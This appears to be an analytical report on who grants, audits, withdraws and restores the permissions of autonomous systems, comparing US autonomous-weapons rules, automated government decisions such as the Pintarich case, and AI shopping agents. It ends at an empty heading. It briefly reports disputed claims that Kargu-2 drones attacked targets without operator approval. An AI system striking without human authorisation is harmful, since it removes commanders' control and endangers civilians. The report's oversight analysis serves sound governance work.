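# Who sets, audits and withdraws the permissions of autonomous systems: weapons, government decisions and commercial agents

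## What it means to permit an autonomous system to act

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. Some are weapons. Some are decision systems, which are software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person. Others are AI agents, which run on a language model and use tools such as browsers, accounts and payment methods. People therefore have to decide in advance what the system may do, check afterwards what it did, and keep some means of stopping it. Armed forces, government agencies and companies divide that work in different ways.

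Take a weapon first. A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that stays in the air over an area until it finds a target, then flies into it. Suppose a commander approves a stretch of enemy ground for two hours, and for armoured vehicles only. The munition may find and strike a tank there without calling back. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from its operator. (The department is the Pentagon; the Trump administration calls it the Department of War.)

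Suppose a benefits agency runs a program that compares the earnings a claimant reported with the tax office's figures. Where the two differ, the program works out an overpayment and sends the claimant a letter telling them to repay it, without any official opening the file first.

A person asks an AI agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120 and gives it access to a stored card. The agent compares shops, picks a pair and pays. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's guide to such purchases, distinguishes express instructions from implied ones. An implied instruction, such as a request for the regular grocery order every Sunday, leaves the agent some discretion. If the buyer complains, one of the first questions is whether the agent did only what the buyer had permitted.

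### Ability, permission and authority

Ability is what a system can technically do. The card in the shopping case might have a credit limit of $5,000, and an agent with its details can spend all of it. Permission is narrower than ability. A system's permitted scope is the set of actions it may take, with their conditions, limits and duration, and in this case it stops at $120. Authority is a person's or body's recognised power to set that scope. If the card belongs to the buyer's employer, who issued it for travel, a $110 pair of shoes is within the permitted scope, but the buyer has no authority to permit the purchase.

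A weapon can be capable of much more than it is permitted to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision on each target. This limit comes from the drone's design and standard procedure, and an armed force could presumably change both without buying a new aircraft. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a weapon attacked on its own or an operator approved the target. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked on their own in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

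The wording of a permission can also leave unclear what it allows. An example in Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. The grocery agent has a milder version of this problem whenever the usual brand is out of stock. Even the phrase "target selection", on which most definitions of an autonomous weapon rest, has no authoritative or universally accepted meaning, as Sari (2026) points out.

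In the benefits case, the agency lacked the authority to give the program its permission. The statute does not let the agency treat a mismatch in the figures as proof of a debt, so every letter may be unlawful even if the program handles every file exactly as the agency set it up to. Testing the software would not reveal this problem, because the software works as intended.

Designers of agent software can build in a similar fault. *Overlaying Governance*, a design discussed in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), lets anyone with access to data pass that access on to an agent, and gives the data's owner no separate say. Every step is then authorized, even though the owner may never have agreed to any of it.

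Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, object to calling whole systems autonomous, since a system may be autonomous in some functions and not in others. For example, a drone can steer itself while a person picks the target. In their view, the people who field such a system should state which functions run autonomously, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice.

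### Delegation

Delegation means passing part of one's authority to another person, organisation or system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that it involves more than dividing up a task, because the delegator also assigns responsibility and authority, which makes somebody accountable for the result. This account fits people and companies better than machines, since a subcontractor can pay damages and a lieutenant can face a court martial, but a drone can do neither. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey takes the usual position in military law, that an AI system bears no legal responsibility and the commander who uses it remains fully responsible. Authority to act may therefore pass to a machine while responsibility stays with the person who delegated it.

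*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists what a delegated permission should contain: the resource, the operation allowed on it, limits on values, an expiry date, any approval still needed, and whether the recipient may pass the permission on. If the recipient may pass it on, the permission should not grow at any handover. For example, a shopping agent with $120 to spend can give a helper program at most $120. Each handover should also preserve the link to the person or institution that granted the original permission.

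*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates establishing who acts for whom from limiting what they may do. A shop may know that an agent works for a customer and still not know whether the customer wanted the shoes the agent is buying.

When AI agents instruct other agents in a long chain, a small misreading at the top can pass all the way down without any agent questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues describe this problem with a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current AI models, safety training and system instructions set that range, and a model complies with any request inside it. They propose agents that challenge an ambiguous request or refer it to a person, though such agents are harder to build than to specify.

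### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve each action, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless the person watching it intervenes. A shopping agent that shows a "confirm purchase" button has a human in the loop. One that pays and then sends a message offering ten minutes to cancel has a human on the loop. A munition that flies out of radio contact has neither, so the only human judgment left is the commander's choice of area, hours and targets before launch.

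Officials use phrases such as "human in the loop" loosely. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that this phrase appears nowhere in the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That statement can be consistent with the doctrine, depending on which decisions count as critical.

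Writers disagree about whether either arrangement gives a person real control. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that if a system finishes an action before its supervisor could have stepped in, it acted without authority in practice, whatever the formal chain of command. He would have the system pause before any high-stakes action and abort unless approval arrives in time. Carey thinks approval of each strike has already failed in Ukraine. It needs a radio link, time to decide and an operator who is free to pay attention, and jamming and sheer numbers have removed all three, though he allows that drones on fibre-optic cable keep their link. He thinks an operator who approves machine-picked targets in seconds is doing little more than signing off on them. Annett and Giordano accept that human review takes time but still want to keep it for choosing and attacking targets,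 because they hold that only people can weigh likely civilian harm against military gain.

These are opinion pieces, and none of them measures how well reviewers do under pressure. Their basic disagreement is over whether a few seconds of human attention catch enough mistakes to justify the delay. The answer could easily differ between a tank column and a debt letter, because the letter can wait a few days.

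### Five questions to ask of any system

- Who grants the permission?
- Who can narrow it?
- Who keeps the record of what the system did, and who reads it?
- Who can withdraw the permission, and how fast?
- Who may give it back?

Different people often hold the power to grant a system's permissions and the power to narrow them. A local benefits office, for example, might be allowed to exempt claimants in hospital from automatic letters but not to extend the system to a new class of debt.

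Annett and Giordano want a continuous archive of what a military system did, how it reached its decisions and what its operators entered. Such an archive is of little use until someone reads it. An audit is an examination, by someone other than the operator, of whether the system stayed within its permitted scope. Because the organisation that runs the system usually holds the archive, the auditor generally depends on the operator for evidence. Carey's proposal has one clear merit for auditing. He would have commanders divide the battlefield into cells and set for each how much a weapon may do alone and for how long, with a record of who set each limit, when they set it and when it expires. An investigator could then determine whether the commander classified the cell correctly.

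Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission already granted, together with the steps that make the withdrawal take effect. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act inside people's online accounts, lists those steps: cancel the live credentials, stop any pending action and, where the rules require it, delete the data. The user should be able to do this without closing the account. Revocation must take effect before the agent acts. It is too late to stop a purchase once the agent has paid, and a munition beyond radio range cannot receive an order to stop. An expiry time avoids this problem because the withdrawal is arranged in advance. Under Carey's scheme, the crew load the boundary and the time limit before launch, and when time runs out the weapon switches to its most restrictive mode without needing a message. He concedes that onboard navigation drifts under jamming, so the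 spatial boundary is only as accurate as the aircraft's estimate of its own position.

Withdrawing a permission does not undo what the system has already done. If the agency switches off its debt program, the program sends no new letters, but people who have already received one still face a demand until the agency cancels it. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the properties that should determine how much freedom to delegate, and they class even an email to an outsider as irreversible.

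Reinstatement, or restoring a withdrawn permission, gets the least attention of the five. In Carey's scheme, the weapon stays restricted until it receives a new designation, so the commander must assess the ground again. Elsewhere, the employee who switched a system off may be able to switch it back on without the fault being fixed.

### Who holds a piece of each power

In every sector, several parties share control over an autonomous system's permissions. The operator is the organisation or person that puts the system to use, though Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon reserves the word for an individual who operates a platform or weapon. The provider builds or supplies the model or system. In this report, a platform is a service through which the system acts, such as a shop's website or a payment network.

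| Party | Loitering munition | Debt notice | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Funds weapons, questions officials | Passes the statute behind the debt | Passes consumer and contract law |
| Agency or commander | Approves the weapon, then the area and hours | Adopts the program and its rules | Enforces consumer law, mostly afterwards |
| Operator | Launches it and, given a link, calls it off | Runs it daily; often the agency itself | The buyer, or a firm acting for the buyer |
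| Provider | Supplies and updates the software | Supplies and maintains the software | Supplies the model and can suspend access |
| Platform | Carries the communications | Supplies data, delivers letters | Accepts or refuses the purchase |
| User or person affected | People on the ground, who have no say | The claimant, who can object or appeal | The buyer, who sets the limit and can cancel |

Some of this division is deliberate. The Pentagon is planning a new command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the budget powers the defense secretary has in mind may need new legislation. Individual legislators can write letters that embarrass a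 department into answering questions, but they cannot withdraw a weapon's permission to operate on their own. Senator Gallego (2026), for example, wrote to the Pentagon to ask what safeguards protect civilians in host nations from autonomous weapons.

The rest of the division comes from dependence. A person needs a recognised right to authorise an action, but anyone who controls something the system needs, such as a data feed, a network or a login, can stop it without that right. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) rests on the principle that the user must always be the "ultimate authority". Yet the merchant checks that the agent has approval to buy the particular items, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the buyer's payment credential covers the purchase. Either can end the purchase by declining, even though neither could authorise the agent to spend the buyer's money.

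An AI company cannot order a strike, but if its model runs inside a military system, it may be able to switch the model off or change it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security tells agencies to ensure that nobody, including companies, can switch off, weaken or alter the AI that US forces rely on without prior approval, presumably because some outsiders could otherwise do so. The instruction followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic sought contractual limits on military use of its model and the Pentagon demanded every use it deemed lawful, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports.

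Legal authority over a system also doesn't guarantee the ability to control it. A commander with legal authority over a munition cannot recall it if jamming blocks the signal. A court may rule a class of debt notices unlawful, but the program that produces them keeps running until a technician changes it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Written rules show who is meant to decide, but not whether that person ever did. Technical designs show what a system could enforce once built and turned on. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that adoption figures separate products that merely offer a protocol from those that pass hostile tests of it, which suggests that the two can differ widely. Experiments show what happens on tasks the researchers chose. Inquiries and incident reports often show in detail what went wrong, but they cover only cases bad enough for someone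 to investigate, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Court and contract disputes show who won, sometimes on a procedural point that leaves the larger question open. Audits show only what the auditor checked. For example, an auditor can confirm that every debt letter followed the agency's settings without establishing whether the agency had the power to send them.

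## Military rules: who authorises an autonomous weapon

A loitering munition that may strike any armoured vehicle it finds in one area for two hours is an autonomous weapon under US rules. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a type of tank is not. A commander who orders strikes on "armoured vehicles" therefore leaves the choice of each target to the munition.

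The classification determines who must approve the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary procurement. Autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon and that the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The central definition barely changed. The revision replaced "a human operator", the 2012 wording quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, with "an operator", which the new glossary defines as a person.

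### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four classes of weapon can reach the field without the senior signatures:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous systems that defend a staffed base, or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, against sudden or mass attack;
- supervised autonomous systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

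The supervised systems may select only "materiel" as targets, meaning equipment, such as an incoming missile, rather than people as such. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, points out that two such weapons, the Navy's Phalanx gun and the Army's Patriot battery, have for decades been able to select and engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot.

Procurement rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon belongs in an exempt class, once before development and again before fielding, but the three officials need not see the record. A working group of Pentagon offices advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval, at the request of the service or agency responsible for it. A service that wants to field a weapon quickly therefore has considerable influence over whether anyone senior reviews it. The combatant commanders,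 who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must later make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its class without senior approval.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles or any cyber capabilities. The cyber exclusion is odd because the directive otherwise covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force. A program that selected networks to attack on its own would need no approval under the directive, whatever damage it could do, though other Pentagon rules may well apply.

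### Two rounds of approval

The head of a military service, Special Operations Command or a defence agency submits the weapon for approval before "formal development". That stage begins after the preliminary design review in smaller programmes, and at a set procurement milestone in the largest ones. Engineers can therefore do a lot of work on an autonomous weapon before anyone senior has to approve it. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, which means making it available for operations rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. A prototype that troops take into combat also needs this second approval.

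| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have covered controls, training and doctrine |
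| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards exist, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Both rounds depend on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the directive does not define. The directive does require that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, tell their own actions from the machine's, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

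The legal review must cover domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The services must review modified weapons as well as new ones, and the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates the work. The review assesses the weapon, and the people who order and carry out a particular attack must still judge whether that attack is lawful.

Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also check that software changes made after the first operational tests have not damaged critical safety features. Any new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

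These requirements matter most for weapons that use machine learning, because an update can change what such a weapon attacks without any change to the hardware. A change of location can be as serious. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. The directive requires fresh approval if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, which depends on someone noticing the difference and judging it substantial.

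If a weapon uses AI, the officials must also check that it is consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI plan. Government auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

If the military need is urgent, any of the four officials in the two rounds can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. At least formally, the services still have separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

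The directive covers granting approval in much more detail than withdrawing it. Before a weapon is fielded, the officials check that operators can deactivate its functions and that monitoring is in place. But the directive has no procedure for withdrawing approval if monitoring reveals a serious fault. Presumably the officials who gave the approval could rescind it, and a service could stop using its own weapon, but neither has a stated duty to do so within a set time.

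### The commander's limits

After the munition is approved for fielding, a commander still has to decide whether to use it. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when, where and against whom they may use force, limit that choice. They might forbid strikes within a kilometre of a hospital, for example, or require a higher headquarters to approve any attack inside a town. The commander can then add further limits, such as cutting the two hours to one or excluding a road that refugees are using.

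Commanders may narrow a weapon's permitted use but not widen it. The directive requires them to use each weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval. If the officials approved the munition for use against armoured vehicles in open desert, a commander who uses it against lorries in a city exceeds that approval, even if the rules of engagement allow attacks on lorries.

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to strike, in April 2026. The new edition is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders know it mainly through a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The latest public edition dates from 2018. A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees a shift to AI that initiates actions while humans monitor, and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also cautions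 against relying on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but does not supply any.

The Pentagon, however, has said publicly that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), an official went further and claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities.

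That assurance describes the directive poorly, since much of the directive concerns how to approve weapons that need no further human input. It is also hard to reconcile with Phalanx and Patriot. The officials may have meant only newer AI, not older rule-based weapons, or they may count the person who activates a weapon as being in the loop. Either reading makes the assurance weaker than it sounds. However, Just Security knew of no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use.

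### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also requires a review every year, which according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

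One stated aim of the memorandum is to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase Senator Gallego quoted in his letter to the Pentagon of 12 June. He asked about civilian safety, how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that the host country expels US forces. He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS he had heard nothing.

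Horowitz is less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys, though he would like Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

Outside proposals for the new text mostly concern definitions. Just Security wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and to decide how to classify AI agents that plan military operations. CSIS proposes a bigger change. It argues that reviewers look at the drone, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. It would count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human input as an autonomous weapon, whether it sits in a munition or runs on a server.

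CSIS thinks the existing definition already covers such software in principle, because it depends on what the human does rather than what the system is made of. That seems right, but a service can still argue that a targeting program is not a "weapon system" and so falls outside the directive. A broader definition would prevent that argument, but it could also send many more systems to the same few officials when the White House wants faster approvals.

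### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has already changed how officials approve weapons that shoot down or jam drones, in a memo signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that coordinates defences against drones. If an approving official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Lawyers should finish a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

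A "corrected copy" dated 5 November added to the pressure by requiring officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Under the new version, completed legal reviews still go to the general counsel's office, but through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The task force's job includes coordinating the purchase of these weapons.

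The memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise any breach of law, according to the Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The procedures for fielding a weapon still matter a great deal, because a counter-drone system that picks its own targets would often fall within the base-defence or jamming exemptions, in which case the three senior officials would not review it.

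Under the memo's published terms, an official who refuses approval must sign an explanation that goes to the task force. An official who approves has no similar duty, so a doubtful reviewer has an obvious reason to approve. There are still good reasons for the memo. Drones have been flying over US bases, and an unsigned refusal is hard to challenge. Interim approvals with an end date are also safer than permanent ones, because they lapse without anyone having to revoke them.

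### Autonomous Warfare Command

Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced plans for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly operational by 1 October. Under the planners' memo, the defense secretary would delegate "available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation they want. Sources disagree about how much he could do this way. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs statutory authorization, while National Law Review interprets existing law as allowing the president to create one.

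As reported, neither the announcement nor the memo gives the new command power to approve autonomous weapons, so the directive's three officials presumably keep that power. But the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 (the NDAA) would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and authority over operational tests. The commander who wants to field drones would then also run the tests of whether they are ready. At present a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the standards for those tests. The proposal may not survive. Defense Daily's headline in early December was *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

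### What Congress learns, and when

Congress does not approve individual autonomous weapons under the directive, but it controls funding, passes legislation and can require the Pentagon to provide information. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the topics the Pentagon must cover in its periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

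Troops could use the weapon within the thirty days, so the notice lets Congress object to a waiver but not prevent one. Deciding that a weapon belongs in an exempt class isn't a waiver, so this section doesn't require notice of it. The duty to notify also covers "any successor directive", so simply renumbering the directive wouldn't end it. But if the 2026 update abolished the senior review, the Pentagon would have no waivers to report.

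The Senate's 2027 bill, as it stood in June 2026, would go further. NOTUS reported that it would ban the military from using AI to decide whether to deploy a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not specify what that judgment would involve. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, and would put some of the directive's testing rules into statute, so a defense secretary could no longer rewrite them.

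### Russia, Ukraine and the UN talks

In the war in Ukraine, commanders much nearer the front decide whether to attack. According to CSIS, a typical drone strike on either side takes three to six people, including one such commander. This describes what units do, not what their written rules require. Russia may already leave the decision to some weapons. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a radio link. CSIS is inconsistent about how far this has gone. It writes in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It consistently says that Russia works without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western forces accept. If so, Russia has no equivalent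 of the Pentagon's three signatures.

International rules could in theory bind both countries. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, agreed to have experts discuss lethal autonomous weapons. A formal group of government experts, open to all members, followed and was still discussing draft text in 2025. The UN's New Agenda for Peace had set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant".

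By June 2026 the talks had not met these goals. Just Security attributes much of this failure to disagreement over definitions, since governments can hardly agree on a ban without agreeing which weapons it would cover. The convention's members were due to discuss the issue again at a review conference in November 2026.

### Is "appropriate" a usable standard?

The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. This is reasonable. A ship's crew under missile attack may have only a few seconds to respond and no civilians nearby, while someone sending a munition to hunt vehicles near a village has more time but a much greater risk of harming civilians. A single rule strict enough to protect the village could prevent the crew from defending the ship in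 time.

The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody has agreed what the phrase means, so it is hard to show that any weapon or commander has failed to meet the standard. Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", but Just Security calls that term equally ambiguous.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon can use lethal force. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The group bases the figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation. It says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven.

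The evidence for five seconds is thin. One of the two studies the group cites for it measured how long drivers in a laboratory need to understand a traffic scene, which is a different task from deciding whether a vehicle on a screen belongs to the enemy. The group also concedes that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator cannot take in a machine's recommendation and override it in time, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. The group responds that five seconds is necessary for judgment but not sufficient, since operators also need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

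Its better argument is that if a statute required a delay, commanders would need a reason each time they skipped it. At present, a military service can get approval for a weapon that attacks without human confirmation, and every later use can rest on that approval.

Jamming is the main practical difficulty. A munition out of radio contact cannot give anyone the required five seconds, so it would have to abandon the attack or proceed under a waiver. On a heavily jammed battlefield, waivers could become routine. The group itself calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomy.

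CSIS argues that "indefinite caution" has drawbacks too, because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. It does not address the five-second rule, and a delay in combat would not obstruct the experiments it recommends, which would take place in training exercises. Senator Mike Rounds objects more generally that new technology can make detailed policy obsolete within six months. This objection is weaker against a minimum decision time, because the time a person needs to understand a scene changes far more slowly than software does.

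The word "appropriate" has some use at the approval stage, where officials can look at the controls, ask for test results and refuse. It is much less useful after an attack. An investigator can establish whether the munition stayed within its area and its two hours, but not whether the commander exercised an appropriate level of judgment, unless someone wrote down beforehand what that level was. The approving officials could write this down for each weapon, stating how long an operator must have and what the operator must be able to see. A second proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation is similar. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, the supplier would have to provide a document listing the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and the uses for which it is not certified.

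## Public law: who authorises an automated government decision

Officials have only the powers that the law gives them, and for taxes and benefits that law is almost always a statute. A court can set aside anything they do beyond those powers, even if it was sensible. The agency with the debt program therefore needs the legislature's permission both to claim a debt on the evidence it has and to let a program exercise that power in place of a person.

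The second permission is a problem because statutes usually give a power to one office-holder, such as a minister, who cannot read every file. British and Australian courts deal with this through the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 English case. The owners of a food factory objected that a civil servant, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition it. The Court of Appeal held that the civil servant's decision was legally the minister's own, since no minister could handle everything personally and the minister answered to Parliament for the result.

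Carltona probably does not cover decisions made by a program, because its reasoning depends on a responsible official whom the minister can question, correct or remove. If no official has looked at the case, there is no official's decision to treat as the minister's. An agency could reply that the program is only a tool of the officials who run it, like a calculator, but that argument works for arithmetic and not for a case no official has looked at.

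Some legislatures have enacted deeming clauses, which treat a computer's output as the office-holder's own decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the minister's benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. Australian social security law has a similar clause. These clauses give claimants a decision they can appeal and someone who must answer for it, but they cannot give a program a power that the office-holder lacks. A debt letter that the office-holder had no power to send would still have no legal basis if a program sent it. Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme that a royal commission found unlawful in 2023, had much the same fault.

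Deeming clauses are safest for questions with one right answer, such as whether a claimant has turned 67. Many statutes instead require judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission Australian bills, gives the examples of whether a person is "fit and proper", whether they have made reasonable efforts, and whether a course of action is in the public interest. Senate committees look for bills that would let a system make such decisions, or that would apply fixed criteria where each case needs deciding on its merits. A program that suspends everyone who misses two appointments applies fixed criteria in this way if, under the statute, the decision depends on whether the claimant had a reasonable excuse.

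### Pintarich and the letter nobody decided to send

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The commissioner, who could waive it, had delegated that power to a deputy, and an officer in Hobart handled the request in the deputy's name. In December 2014 the officer typed some details into a template. The system produced a letter accepting a lump sum of $839,115.43 that included interest, and the officer did not read it. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

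In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision to waive any interest. They said a decision requires both a conclusion reached by someone and an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and called the circumstances unusual.

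Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, so a test that requires a human mental process was becoming out of date. He also thought an agency should not be able to disown a letter by citing what its officer privately meant. The High Court refused leave to appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

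The judges did not have to decide what happens when no person is involved and the statute has no deeming clause, because a person did handle this file and the letter misstated his conclusion. Under the majority's test, a letter with no human conclusion behind it would not be a decision. The agency could not rely on it, but the recipient might also have no "decision" to challenge under the usual judicial review statute. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether the traditional doctrines still suit such cases, and *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the same judgment, argues for a flexible reading of "decision" in that statute. Kerr seems right about the practical effect, at least, since the taxpayer bore the consequences of the tax office's mistake.

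Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The royal commission called for one, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, but private members' bills rarely pass without government support. For now, whether an Australian agency may automate a decision depends largely on the statute governing that decision.

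From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* explains. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related to making a decision". In its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), the privacy regulator, the OAIC, used a fictional case of generative AI with human oversight to seek views on what those words mean. Complying with this duty does not give an agency the legal power to make the decision.

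### The United States: the agency approves its own system

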